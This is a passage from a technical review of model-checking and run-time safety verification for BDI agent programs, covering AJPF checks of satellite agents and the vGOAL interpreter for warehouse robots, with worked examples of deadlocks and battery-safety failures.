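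A Gwendolen agent makes the decisions, while conventional control software steers the satellite and calculates routes. A component between them turns measurements into beliefs. For example, when the pressure in a fuel line drops, it gives the agent the belief that the thruster is broken. All the agent's information about the satellite comes through this component, so Dennis and colleagues could read its code and list every belief that might reach the agent.

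For the check, Dennis and colleagues replaced the control software, the satellite and outer space with a small program that sends the agent arbitrary beliefs from the list. Each time the agent acts, any belief on the list may arrive or fail to arrive, and AJPF explores all the combinations. The agent may ask for a route and never receive one, or be told that a thruster is broken just after repairing it. The researchers made one simplifying assumption, that the agent thinks instantaneously, so its information changes only when it acts.

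In such an environment, the agent cannot be certain of reaching its position, because it might never receive a route. Dennis and colleagues therefore put assumptions into the property:

- If the agent asks for a route, it will eventually believe it has one.
- If it follows a route, it will eventually believe it has arrived.

Under these assumptions, AJPF showed that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position in the middle of the line. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, but AJPF established that the agent does its own part in between by requesting the route, following it and then holding its position, without getting stuck.

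Dennis and colleagues then allowed thrusters to break. The table gives the results for three of their checks.

| Thrusters that may break | What AJPF showed | Beliefs that may arrive | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and flying succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| x only | The same, if every switch of fuel line also works and no break forces the agent to abort | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
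| x, y and z | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

Two beliefs that may each be present or absent allow 4 combinations, and eight allow 256. The properties also differ from row to row, so the extra beliefs are not the only reason for the longer times. The last property is weaker than the others because the agent satisfies it just by noticing a broken thruster. Dennis and colleagues could not check the stronger property for all three thrusters because the additional assumptions made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

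The checks also found errors in the satellite code, which the developers had already tested in simulation, where an agent called a "gremlin" caused hardware failures, and on physical models, which they pushed off course. The code lacked plans for some rapid changes, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster breaking again. The developers added the missing plans. Like the parcel robot's closed gripper, these errors depend on the order of events, and they are probably the best evidence in the study that an exhaustive check is worth the effort.

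### Correct decisions and false beliefs

AJPF's result for the satellite concerns what the agent believes, so a satellite with a faulty sensor could satisfy every property in the table while drifting away from the line. To prove that the satellite reaches its position, engineers must also show by other means, such as an analysis of the sensors, that the agent believes it is in position only when it is. They can then combine the two results in a logical proof.

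Dennis and colleagues give a small example of such a proof for the rescue robot. They used AJPF to show that the robot eventually believes it has visited every square unless it believes it has seen a person. If the robot's sensors and motors work correctly, and there is a person on the grid who does not move, then the robot will find that person. They confirmed this for the three-by-three grid with an automatic theorem prover. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

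The safety argument for the cruise control agent has two halves, and an error between them can go undetected. Other researchers had proved that a car avoids collisions if it follows certain rules, one of which is to accelerate freely only at a safe distance from the car in front. AJPF showed that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Dennis and colleagues assume that this distance is calculated correctly. If a programmer left out the distance the car covers during its reaction time, AJPF would return the same favourable result, but at 30 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second, the agent could accelerate when the gap is 15 metres too short.

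The wording of a property about beliefs needs care. In their introduction, Dennis and colleagues explain their safety property as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but their formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. A robot without a charge sensor might satisfy the first version because it has no beliefs about its battery, but it would not satisfy the second.

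Dennis and colleagues accept the restriction to beliefs for several reasons. They consider it impossible to verify an autonomous system exhaustively together with its environment. A model of the real world needs many simplifications, and users and sometimes even the modellers overlook them when they are buried in the model. If the assumptions are stated in the property instead, anyone can read them. In many of the systems they study, the agent replaces a human pilot or operator and the control software is already trusted, so the main question is whether the agent would decide as a human would with the same information.

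This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and it partly solves the problem of the missing arrow in the parcel robot's graph. The developer does not have to imagine when a thruster might break, because AJPF tries every moment at which the agent acts, but "broken thruster" has to be on the list of possible inputs. Dennis and colleagues compiled their lists by hand and suggested automating this step so that no input is overlooked. They also deliberately left out some inputs. When they checked several satellites together, they excluded broken thrusters to save time, and they did not consider corrupted messages or messages from hostile agents.

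The lists can also contain too much. In the cruise control example, AJPF explored cases in which the driver was braking and accelerating at once. A property that holds for all combinations also holds for the realistic ones, so extra combinations cannot make AJPF approve a bad program, but they take time to check and can make it reject a good one. Dennis and colleagues add that simultaneous braking and accelerating may be a realistic input, because a broken sensor could report it.

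### The cost of running the real code

Dennis and colleagues call AJPF's slowness their most urgent problem. To find each new state, AJPF has to execute the interpreter's code, whereas SPIN works on a much simpler model. The time a check takes depends on the number of states and on how much reasoning the agent does between them. A check of the agent that leads the satellites as they change formation from a square to a line covered 3,333 states and took 1 hour and 5 minutes. The check in which only the x thruster breaks covered nearly as many states in 7 minutes.

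Dennis and colleagues reduced the computation needed by checking each satellite separately and then combining the results, so AJPF never had to explore all the agents' states together. Slicing also reduces computation, by removing the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues developed an algorithm for slicing AgentSpeak programs and applied it to a scenario based on the routine tasks of Mars rovers.

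Dennis and colleagues report early work on an alternative, in which AJPF explores an agent program and exports the resulting graph to SPIN or another model checker, such as NuSMV or MCMAS. SPIN also checked a model for AgentSpeak(F), but that model came from a separate translation of the program, whereas this one comes from running the interpreter. Two research groups had earlier used related methods for Brahms, another agent language. Both rewrote Brahms programs in Java, but one then exported them directly to SPIN, while the other used JPF to generate the model. vGOAL later took a different approach, with its own checker, whose timings appear in a later section.

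Exporting to PRISM would add probabilities. Dennis and colleagues had only begun to investigate this, but they give an illustrative example of the result they want: if sensor data are correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97 per cent of the time. For a satellite, such a result would be more useful than assuming that every route leads to its destination, which no engineer can guarantee.

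Slow checks are especially a problem for agents that change after deployment, such as the Mars rover that learns new descriptions of its actions. Stringer and colleagues hope to identify changes that require no new check. AJPF can check the rover's revised plans but not its learning algorithm, which the researchers say nobody can yet verify directly.

### A design for robots in nuclear waste stores

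In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design in which a BDI agent makes all the high-level decisions and machine learning is limited to narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. They recommend Gwendolen and AJPF as a way to verify the agent's decisions. Before the robot starts work, AJPF checks the code the agent will run, so the check does not slow the robot down. They had not yet implemented the design, and they report no new results from AJPF.

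The example is a rover that patrols a store for low-level radioactive waste. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints and must keep a certain distance from the steel drums. All its sensor data and decisions pass through one central component, which also answers questions. If the rover turns away from a waypoint, an operator can ask why. The rover might report that its sensors show an obstacle and attach a picture so the operator can check.

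This helps with errors that AJPF cannot detect. If the image recognition mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover's decision to turn away is correct given its beliefs, so AJPF would not report an error. The operator, however, can see the mistake in the picture. A missed obstacle is harder to notice, because the rover gives no sign of the error until it hits the obstacle.

An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum. The agent would then test the instruction without moving and report which rule prevents it. Adding this ability would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. The test would show how the rover responds to one instruction in its present state, whereas AJPF can check that the rover never chooses a waypoint it believes to be too close, whichever of the listed beliefs it receives.

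## vGOAL: warehouse robots that decide from a specification

AJPF checks an agent program only before the robot starts work. Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet, computer scientists at KU Leuven in Belgium, wanted the interpreter to check its decisions for safety while the robots are moving. In *vGOAL* (2023), they kept the part of GOAL that derives decisions from rules and left out parts they did not need, such as descriptions of the environment. They also connected their interpreter to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of software for building robots.

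Their test case is a warehouse in which three mobile robots, A1, A2 and A3, carry workpieces to a delivery station. The specification divides the floor into nine locations:

| Location | Use | Permission needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | All safe floor outside the other locations | No |
| P2 | Delivery station | Yes |
| P3, P4 | Pick-up stations | Yes |
| P5 | Waiting point for the charging stations | Yes |
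| P6, P7, P8 | Charging stations | Yes |
| P9 | Unsafe area | Robots must keep out |

A fourth agent, C, which has no body or goals, records which locations are free and grants permission to enter them.

The interpreter makes only the high-level decisions, such as driving to P4 or picking up a workpiece, while other software steers the robots. In their conference slides, Yang and Holvoet note that a safe warehouse also needs safe low-level code and safe hardware. If two robots meet on the open floor of P1, where neither needs permission, they depend on the steering software to avoid a collision.

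### What the developer writes

A vGOAL specification describes each agent by its name, beliefs, goals, and sent and received messages. The rest applies to all the agents:

| Part | Purpose | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Derives further beliefs | A workpiece at P4 is available |
| Constraints | Identify what would serve the current goal | The robot should pick up workpiece 2 |
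| Action rules | Turn constraints into actions | Pick it up |
| Message rules | Turn constraints into messages | Ask C for access to P4 |
| Event rules | Respond to messages and errors, and change goals | Adopt the goal of being at P4 |
| Action effects | Update beliefs after an action | The robot holds workpiece 2 |
| Domains | List the values a variable can take | The workpieces |

Some beliefs come from sensors, which report a robot's location, whether it has docked, and its battery level. The developer supplies the others in advance, such as each workpiece's location. If a warehouse worker moves workpiece 2 from P4 to P3, these sensors do not correct the belief, and the robot still drives to P4.

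At each step of its reasoning, the interpreter must determine exactly which facts follow from the rules. It uses the minimal model, a set of facts that satisfies all the rules but would not if any facts were removed. Suppose the only fact is that workpiece 2 is at P4, and the only rule is that workpieces at P4 are available. The minimal model contains this fact and the availability of workpiece 2. A larger set in which workpiece 1 is also available would satisfy the rule too, but nothing given implies that workpiece 1 is available.

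Restrictions on variables ensure that the interpreter can find such a model. Each variable must have a finite domain, so a rule about all workpieces becomes a finite list of rules, one for each workpiece. A quantifier ("for all" or "there exists") must introduce every variable, because the quantifier determines how the interpreter expands the rule. Once the expansion has removed all variables, the interpreter can start with the known facts and add whatever the rules imply until nothing new follows. This process must end because there are only finitely many possible facts.

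The last restriction forbids negative recursion, in which a fact depends on its own absence, directly or through other rules. For example, robots at a crossing might have two rules: robot 1 goes if robot 2 does not, and robot 2 goes if robot 1 does not. A model in which only robot 1 goes satisfies both rules, and so does one in which only robot 2 goes. Neither model is smaller than the other, so the rules do not determine which robot should go.

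Even a single rule with "not" can have two minimal models. The rule "if the aisle is not blocked, it is clear" holds if the only fact is that the aisle is clear, and also if the only fact is that it is blocked. But without negative recursion, the interpreter can settle the facts in order and reach one answer. It finds no support for "blocked", so it treats it as false, as the hungry cat's program did with a missing fact, and then derives "clear".

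### One pickup decision

Suppose A3 has docked at P4, workpiece 2 is there, and the robot's current goal includes holding workpiece 2. The published rules for this decision, slightly simplified, are:

```
knowledge:   for all w:     on(w,4)  ->  available(w)
constraint:  for all w, y:  a-goal holding(w), not holding(y),
                            docked(4), available(w)  ->  A(w)
action:      for all w:     A(w)  ->  pickup(w)
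effect:      for all w,y,p: pickup(w), not holding(y), on(w,p)
                            ->  holding(w), not on(w,p)
```

The interpreter goes through six stages in each cycle:

1. **Beliefs and goal.** It combines A3's stored beliefs with the knowledge base and derives that workpiece 2 is available. It also marks `holding(2)` as a current goal.
2. **Constraints.** All the conditions of the constraint are true for workpiece 2, so the interpreter derives `A(2)`. If workpiece 1 is at P3, this rule does not derive `A(1)`.
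3. **Actions.** From `A(2)` it derives `pickup(2)`.
4. **Messages.** It looks for messages to send only if it has found no action, so it skips this stage for A3.
5. **Events.** It applies the event rules to the messages A3 received in the previous cycle and to A3's beliefs and goals.
6. **Communication.** It delivers the messages that the agents have sent.

The effect rule then replaces the belief that workpiece 2 is at P4 with the belief that A3 is holding it. A3 has now achieved the goal of holding workpiece 2, so it does not try to pick the workpiece up again.

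A developer must know the interpreter's conventions to read a rule correctly, as the condition `not holding(y)` shows. The intended meaning is presumably that the robot holds no workpieces. In standard logic, however, a rule beginning "for all y" would apply as soon as there was one workpiece the robot was not holding. A robot carrying workpiece 1 would satisfy the condition because it was not also carrying workpiece 3.

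The listed sensors do not report whether a robot is holding anything. If the gripper closes without picking up workpiece 2 and no error message arrives, A3 still believes it has the workpiece, drives to P2 and may record a delivery that never took place.

### Asking for permission

A3 needed permission to enter P4 before it could dock there. If a robot has the goal of being at a pick-up station and is carrying nothing, its message rules produce a request to C. Once C has reserved P4 for A3, it replies that P4 is assigned to A3 and deletes its own belief that P4 is idle. If A1 also asks for P4, it has to wait.

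C receives the request at the end of the first cycle and can reply in the second. A3 processes the reply in the event stage of the third cycle. That stage comes after the action stage, so A3 can start driving in the fourth cycle at the earliest.

Under another rule, C marks a reserved location as idle if the robot it was reserved for reports being at a different one. This works when A3 arrives at P4 and no longer needs its charging station. But if A3 reported its position from P1, on the way to P4, the same rule would mark P4 as idle before A3 got there. The rule is safe only if robots report their positions at the right moments, which depends on other rules in the specification.

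Messages are also meant to keep the system going when no agent can act. Yang and Holvoet state that if any agent has a goal, at least one agent will produce an action or process an event, because an agent that cannot decide should ask others for information. The developer must write rules that ensure this, since the syntax also allows a specification in which an agent has a goal that no rule mentions.

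### One goal at a time

A3 starts with a list of two delivery goals, and A1 and A2 start with one each. In an earlier version of the same paper, Yang and Holvoet explain that an agent works on the first goal in its list, called the focused goal, and moves to the next after achieving it. A single goal can require several facts to be true. The instructions `adopt` and `drop` change only the focused goal.

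This is the first-in, first-out schedule from Yao and Logan's experiments, so one delivery can still use up charge that the next one needs. The interpreter doesn't search for a better order, so the developer has to choose one that works.

Rules refer to goals through the test `a-goal`. In the earlier version of the paper, `a-goal p` is true if p follows from the focused goal and the agent does not yet believe p. In the revised version, it is true if p is in the focused goal, which is nearly equivalent if the interpreter removes facts from the goal once the agent believes them. Both definitions are meant to prevent pointless actions, such as driving to P4 when the robot is already there.

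Event rules break a delivery into steps by adding subgoals. In one of the published rules, if a robot's goal is to have a workpiece at P2 and it believes the workpiece is at some other location p, it adopts the subgoal of being at p. For workpiece 2, which is at P4, the robot adopts the subgoal of being at P4, which triggers the request to C. The rules must cover every step. If the rule that leads from being at P4 to holding the workpiece is missing, the robot stops at P4.

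### Errors and empty goal lists

Yang and Holvoet treat errors as facts that the interpreter receives along with the sensor data, so a developer can change how a robot responds to them without changing the interpreter. The 2023 specification lists three non-fatal errors, in docking, picking up and dropping off, and one fatal error, in charging.

After a non-fatal error, the robot drops its focused goal, adopts goals to be at P5 and to charge, and deletes the error from its beliefs. It therefore abandons the delivery after a single failed grip, whereas a CAN agent would try another plan or start again. After a fatal error, the robot reports its location to C, drops all its goals and deletes all its beliefs. The slides add that other active robots take over its remaining goals. A delivery may therefore be more likely to succeed after a fatal error than after a single failed grip.

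The rule for fatal errors is `fatal implies drop all`. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet define a final state as one in which no agent has any goals. Their *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* (2025) describes an interpreter that stops under the same condition, when all the goal lists are empty. An empty list can mean that a robot has delivered everything or that it has broken down. If the last working robot suffers a fatal error, no other robot can take over its goals, and the system reaches a state that looks the same as success.

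Non-fatal errors can have a similar effect. A robot that drops its last delivery goal, drives to P5 and recharges has achieved both of its new goals, so its goal list is also empty. A property that requires every run to end with no goals would hold even if some workpieces never left the shelf. A developer should instead require that every workpiece is at P2, and should keep the record of deliveries outside the robots' beliefs, because a broken robot deletes its beliefs.

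The list of errors has also changed since 2023, when it had four. The 2024 version of the warehouse case includes a new one, a failure of the robot's drive software that crashes the whole system. Whether a specification is sound can therefore depend on which errors count as "realistic circumstances".

### A safety check in every cycle

The warehouse specification states two safety requirements as rules. A robot has the property `safe1` if its battery level is 1 or 2. It has `safe2` if it believes it is at some location and does not believe it is at P9. The interpreter derives these facts along with the robot's other beliefs, so the safety check looks up whether both are present. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* predicted that the time for this check would not grow with the size of the system.

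Both rules use the stricter of the two wordings given by Dennis and colleagues, so a robot with no battery reading or no known position fails the check.

*Verifiably Safe Decision-Making for Autonomous Systems* (Yang, 2023) describes the check as the last of the interpreter's three components. The first processes sensor data, the second derives decisions, and the third passes on only decisions that violate no safety requirement. Yang calls a decision-making component safe if it does not deliberately pursue unsafe behaviour given its beliefs and goals, because nobody can guarantee that a system will always behave safely in an unpredictable world.

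Yang and Holvoet rely on this check when they claim that a sound specification needs no external verification. They contrast vGOAL with GOAL and AgentSpeak, which need separate verification tools, and with Gwendolen, which needs the slow AJPF. The comparison is not quite fair, because AJPF examines every run, while vGOAL's check examines one state during one run. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* makes the same distinction and presents the run-time check as a complement to an analysis of all states. The run-time check covers only safety, since no single state can show that a delivery will eventually happen.

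At the PAAMS conference in 2023, Yang and Holvoet reported more than 100 runs with the three robots, each lasting six to eight minutes, with new sensor data every half second. They found that the safety checks took little time, and that the total time grew almost in proportion to the number of active robots. That growth is plausible because a single program decides for all the robots, one after another.

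The reported total of 72,000 to 96,000 decisions seems to be the number of sensor updates. A six-minute run has 720 updates and an eight-minute run has 960, which gives exactly these totals for 100 runs. Most updates repeated the previous data, and in most cases the interpreter produced one decision or none. The runs therefore tested far fewer different situations than the total suggests.

Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Enhancing Confidence of the vGOAL Interpreter Using SAT Solving*, timed the interpreter's individual steps in the same warehouse. On a laptop, it took about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to process new data and less than 50 microseconds to recognise repeated data. Newer sensor data could therefore arrive before the interpreter had finished its longest step.

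That study also addressed the risk of logical errors in the interpreter. Each time the interpreter computes a minimal model, a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks the result. If the solver finds an error, the interpreter stops. These checks added at most 0.06 seconds per step and found no errors in the experiments.

The published method of translating rules for the solver is wrong. It turns "if c and not d, then f" into two separate requirements, "if c, then f" and "if not d, then f". In the paper's first example, c, d and f are all false. The original rule is then true but "if not d, then f" is false, so the solver would reject a correct result.

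The check can also accept an incorrect conclusion. If the only rule for a conclusion has two conditions, the method requires just one of them to be true. A robot might then pick up a workpiece even though one condition for doing so was false. The experiments raised no alarms, so the program probably differs from the published method, but the paper's proof does not establish that the check is reliable.

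### A safe state with no safe way out

Even if the interpreter reasons perfectly and checks where each decision will lead, it can still lead a robot into an unsafe state. The figures in this example are invented. Battery level 2 means a charge of at least 50 per cent, level 1 means 20 to 49 per cent, and anything lower is level 0, which is unsafe. A drive between any two stations uses 15 percentage points, and a waiting robot also loses charge slowly. The rules allow a robot at its charging station to keep charging or leave for a delivery. Robot A1 leaves with a charge of 45 per cent.

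| Decision | Charge afterwards | Level | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to P3 | 30% | 1 | Allowed |
| Pick up the workpiece | 30% | 1 | Allowed |
| Drive on to P2 | 15% | 0 | Blocked |
| Or: drive back to the charger | 15% | 0 | Blocked |

Every decision that A1 carried out passed the check, and A1 is still in a safe state at P3. But it cannot stay safe, because either drive would take its charge below 20 per cent. Waiting will too, since the battery keeps draining and the check can only block decisions. A1 also fails to deliver the workpiece and occupies a pick-up station that the other robots need.

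The check determines whether a state is safe, but A1 should enter a state only if it can remain safe from then on, which in CTL means that EG safe is true there. To find these states, one can start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove any state from which every possible step leads outside the set. At P3, this first removes the state with 20 per cent charge, because waiting or driving takes the robot below the limit. It then removes the states from 21 to 34 per cent, one by one. The removal stops at 35 per cent, which is just enough charge for the robot to get back to the charger. A robot should therefore not leave for P3 with less than 50 per cent.

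A robot needs 65 per cent to complete the delivery and return, which is enough for three drives plus the 20 per cent that must remain. A rule that lets robots leave at level 2 would not be enough, because a robot that left with 60 per cent could deliver its workpiece but would have 30 per cent at P2, too little to return safely. The developer would have to divide the battery scale more finely or add a separate condition for starting a delivery.

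The example is consistent with Yang and Holvoet's claim, because a specification that lets A1 leave at 45 per cent is not sound by their 2024 definition. But the check passed each of A1's decisions until it was too late, so it cannot replace examining all the states. In Yang's three-stage method, a model checker does examine them to verify that the specification is sound.

Yang's 2023 paper calls a specification sound if at least one feasible and safe plan achieves all the goals, so a model checker using this definition can pass a specification that also allows plans that fail. The battery example meets the definition because A1 could charge to 65 per cent before leaving, but the rules also allow the plan that leaves A1 stranded at P3.

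## Checking the warehouse specification before the robots act

The robot stranded at P3 passed a safety check at every step, so a developer also needs to examine the states that a specification can lead to later. In *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), Yang and Holvoet describe a program that builds a graph of all these states before the robots start work. It then passes the graph to an existing model checker, either NuSMV for CTL properties or Storm for probabilistic properties.

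### From the specification to a graph

The program starts with the agents' initial beliefs and goals and applies vGOAL's rules to find each robot's next decision. It then adds a state for every way these decisions can turn out. In the 2024 version of the warehouse, a robot can move, pick up, drop off or charge, and each action can succeed or fail. If A1 is picking up a workpiece while A2 is dropping one off, there are four possible next states. The program repeats this for each new state until no new states appear. It does not continue from a state in which no agent has any goals, because such a state is final.

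NuSMV needs only this graph and the properties, written in its own input language. Storm also needs a probability for every step, which turns the graph into a Markov chain. The developer lists probabilities for the actions in the specification, and the program multiplies them when several robots act at once. Suppose picking up succeeds with probability 0.95 and dropping off with probability 0.9 (both figures are invented):

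| A1 picks up | A2 drops off | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.855 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.095 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.045 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.005 |

Multiplying is correct only if the robots fail independently. If a fault in the wireless network can stop both, they will fail together more often than once in 200 attempts.

A developer can also introduce an error by leaving out a probability. The program then uses 1 for the missing value and scales the probabilities of the steps out of each state so that they add up to 1. If the developer lists nothing for picking up, success and failure both start at 1, and the scaling reduces each to 0.5. The gripper in the model then fails half the time, although nobody specified this.

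Yang and Holvoet prove that the graph is bisimilar to the specification. Every step that vGOAL's rules allow has a matching step in the graph and vice versa, and matching states agree on the basic facts. The graph and the specification therefore satisfy the same CTL properties. A similar proof covers the Markov chain. Both proofs concern vGOAL's rules as defined on paper, but the running interpreter turned out to differ from them, as the next section explains.

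### How the graph grows

Yang and Holvoet timed the program on a 2020 laptop. Every delivery in their warehouse ends at P2, so the table lists each delivery by its pick-up station.

| A1 | A2 | A3 | States | Building the graph | Checking with NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | P3 | P3 | 1,799 | 90 s | 2 s |
| P3 | P4 | P3 | 3,338 | 213 s | 5 s |
| P3, P3 | P4, P4 | P3, P3 | 16,139 | 3,321 s | 95 s |
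| P3, P4 | P4, P3 | P3, P4 | 22,572 | 6,320 s | 225 s |
| P3, P3, P3 | P4, P4, P4 | P3, P3, P3 | 22,652 | 6,408 s | 220 s |
| P3, P4, P3 | P4, P3, P3 | P3, P4, P3 | 45,743 | 25,023 s | 1,461 s |

The whole process takes less than two minutes when each robot makes one delivery from the same station, but more than seven hours when each makes three mixed deliveries. The second case has 25 times as many states and takes almost 290 times as long. Varying the deliveries also increases the number of states, so six deliveries produce nearly as many states as nine if each robot uses both pick-up stations.

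NuSMV takes up only a small part of the time. Yang and Holvoet (2025) point out in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* that modern model checkers can handle hundreds of millions of states. The slow part is applying the rules to build the graph, which takes about 0.05 seconds per state in the smallest case and 0.55 seconds in the largest. Building the graph for Storm takes almost the same time, and Storm's check takes somewhat longer than NuSMV's.

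Yang and Holvoet describe their process as efficient compared with earlier tools, but they leave a direct comparison with AJPF, Gwendolen's model checker, to future work. With about 3,300 states, the vGOAL process took less than four minutes, while AJPF took 65 minutes for one satellite check. With 16,139 states, the vGOAL process took 57 minutes, while AJPF took 79 minutes for a satellite check with 16,609 states. This comparison is rough because the programs and computers were different. The timings do not establish which tool is faster, but they suggest that any advantage for vGOAL shrinks as the number of states grows.

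### Why longer goal lists eventually add no states

In their 2025 study, Yang and Holvoet compared an original and an improved version of the process in 30 scenarios with one, two or three robots. The improved version stores the next states it has computed and reuses them when it reaches the same state again. According to Yang and Holvoet, the time then grows with the number of states rather than with the number of states multiplied by the number of goals. The improved version was faster in every scenario, and its advantage grew as the system became more complex.

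That growth rate probably covers only part of the work. The 2024 algorithm already reuses earlier results, yet when the number of states doubled from 22,572 to 45,743, the time to build the graph quadrupled, possibly because looking up a state takes longer when there are more of them. Yang and Holvoet do not analyse this.

Yang and Holvoet also found that the number of states levels off as the robots receive more goals. They leave the theory to future work, but the definition of a state suggests an explanation. A state contains each agent's beliefs and only the first goal on its list, which they call the key to merging states. If a robot begins its fifth delivery from P3 with the same beliefs as its second, and the other agents' beliefs and first goals are also the same, the program has already processed that state. The number of such combinations is finite, so once the lists are long enough,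 adding goals produces no new states. In the table above, when A1 and A3 collect only from P3 and A2 only from P4, a second delivery per robot adds 12,801 states and a third adds 6,513.

A developer could therefore check a whole day's work with a fairly short list, provided it is long enough to reach the plateau. This works only if the robots' beliefs do not grow with the number of deliveries. The goals in the 2024 warehouse specify a pick-up station and a destination, whereas the 2023 version had numbered workpieces. If the robots also recorded whether each of ten workpieces had reached P2, that record alone could have 1,024 possible values. Such a record helps detect abandoned deliveries, but each additional workpiece makes the graph larger.

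Yang and Holvoet, whose experiments used at most three robots, write that the number of states also levels off with more agents. This is hard to explain in the same way, because every new robot brings its own beliefs and goals.

Merging states also removes information, a drawback that Yang and Holvoet do not discuss. Suppose a robot has three identical deliveries on its list and begins each one with the same beliefs. After each delivery, it either starts another or finishes, depending on how many are left. The merged state does not record this number, so both steps lead out of it. The graph then contains a path on which the robot delivers workpieces forever, although the real robot stops after three. AF final ("every path reaches a final state") is therefore false in the graph even if every real run ends. In the Markov chain, the scaling would make the number of deliveries random.

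The proof of equivalence does not rule out the extra paths, because it uses the same definition of a state. If the developer shows that no path in the graph leads to an unsafe state, that result still holds for the real paths, since the graph contains all of them. But the extra paths are a problem when the developer wants to show that the work will end.

### Eleven small checks instead of one

A developer cannot wait seven hours after every change to a rule. Yang and Holvoet therefore propose a quick way of finding errors, which replaces the full system with many smaller ones. For the scenario with 45,743 states, it works as follows:

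1. The algorithm takes each robot by itself and shortens its list of goals. It keeps the first goal and adds one copy of each different goal from the rest of the list. For example, P3, P3, P4, P4, P3 becomes P3, P3, P4.
2. It builds a graph for each of these single robots and checks that the robot stays safe and achieves its goals. This requires three checks.
3. It puts all three robots together and gives each only one goal. With two possible goals per robot, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and it checks each of them for safety and achievement.
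4. It reports all violations from the 11 checks.

The single robots have between 125 and 142 states and each take about four seconds to check. The 11 checks together take about 1,500 seconds, compared with about 26,500 seconds for the full system. Yang and Holvoet give the total number of states as 24,355, but the rows of their table add up to 23,955, a difference that does not affect the comparison.

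It may be possible to save more time by checking only four of the eight combinations for this warehouse. Exchanging P3 and P4 throughout a scenario leaves the number of states unchanged, so the two stations are apparently interchangeable in the model. For example, there are 1,799 states whether all three robots collect from P3 or all collect from P4. When two robots collect from P3 and one from P4, however, the number of states depends on which robot goes to P4. It is 2,976 for A1, 3,338 for A2 and 3,660 for A3, presumably because the specification settles simultaneous requests in a fixed order.

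The method avoids long goal lists, but the number of goal combinations to check still grows with each added robot. Ten robots with two possible goals each have 1,024 combinations, and each check involves all ten robots.

### Two robots that block each other

Checking each robot separately cannot reveal a conflict between robots. Suppose, in an invented extension of the warehouse, that robots also carry workpieces between the two pick-up stations and then return to their chargers. A1 has to take a workpiece from P3 to P4, and A2 has to take one from P4 to P3. All their actions succeed. As in Yang and Holvoet's specification, agent C reserves a station for one robot and frees it only when that robot reports being somewhere else.

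| Step | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives permission for P3 | Receives permission for P4 |
| 2 | Drives to P3 and picks up its workpiece | Drives to P4 and picks up its workpiece |
| 3 | Asks for P4, which A2 occupies | Asks for P3, which A1 occupies |
| 4 | Waits at P3 | Waits at P4 |

The fourth step now repeats forever. This is a deadlock, in which each robot waits for something only the other can release.

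Checking each robot alone reveals no problem, because P4 would be free for A1 and P3 would be free for A2. The safety check also passes, since both robots have enough charge and neither is in the unsafe area. The deadlock appears when the algorithm checks the robots together with these two goals. No path in the resulting graph leads to a state where both deliveries are complete, so the achievement property is false.

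A developer could fix the specification by adding a rule that makes A2 back out when both robots are waiting. A2 can move onto the open floor, P1, without permission. Once A2 reports that it is there, C can reserve P4 for A1.

### An error that begins with the second delivery

The quick method can also miss a deadlock. In the ordinary warehouse, where all deliveries end at P2, suppose the developer tries to save time by sending each robot directly from P2 to its next pick-up station, and back to its charger only after its last delivery. A1 and A2 have two deliveries each, all from P3.

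A1 picks up its first workpiece and drives to P2. A2 moves into P3 and picks up its own. A1 drops off its workpiece and asks for P3 to start its second delivery, while A2 asks for P2 to complete its first. Each keeps its current position until it can move into the other's, so both wait forever.

None of the small checks would reveal this deadlock, but a full check with both lists would. A robot working alone can make both deliveries, because P3 is always free when it needs to return there. With one delivery per robot, A1 has no further goal after dropping off its workpiece, so it returns to its charger and A2 can enter P2. The deadlock requires one robot to begin its second delivery while the other is still on its first, and none of the small checks includes that situation.

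This is why Yang and Holvoet's Theorem 4 holds in only one direction. If the quick method finds an error, the specification is not sound, because one failure refutes a claim about all goals. But finding no errors does not show that the specification is sound, because the method covers only the small systems. The quick method is still useful because it takes 25 minutes and detects many simple mistakes, but the full check remains necessary.

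A detected error is a fault in the specification only if the robots are supposed to handle the situation that caused it. For example, if A1 can collect a workpiece only after A2 has brought it to P3, A1 would fail when checked alone, although the two robots would succeed together. The eight combinations may also include pairs of goals that the robots would never pursue at the same time, given the order of their lists. But if the warehouse should accept any jobs in any order, an error in one of these combinations is a fault in the rules.

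Shortening the lists may also cause the check to miss errors. Yang and Holvoet prove (Theorem 3) that a shortened list leads to the same states as the original. Their proof assumes that achieving a goal a second time produces no new states, which is true only if the robot starts with the same beliefs both times. Suppose a robot has four deliveries from P3 and does not recharge between them. The algorithm reduces the list to two deliveries. If the battery becomes too weak on the third, the check will not reach that state. The assumption is more plausible if the robots always return to their chargers and leave with the same battery level.

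### What the checked formulas require

The results also depend on the exact properties, and these are weaker than the description of the method suggests. The pseudocode for the quick method contains the requirement that a goal eventually holds, which in its usual meaning in LTL applies to every path. In their later description, Yang and Holvoet state that the achievement property is about the existence of paths to final states. The experiments from 2024 also concern the existence of a path. Their two formulas are:

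```
EG (non-errors -> EF liveness)
P>0 [non-errors U (non-errors and liveness)]
```

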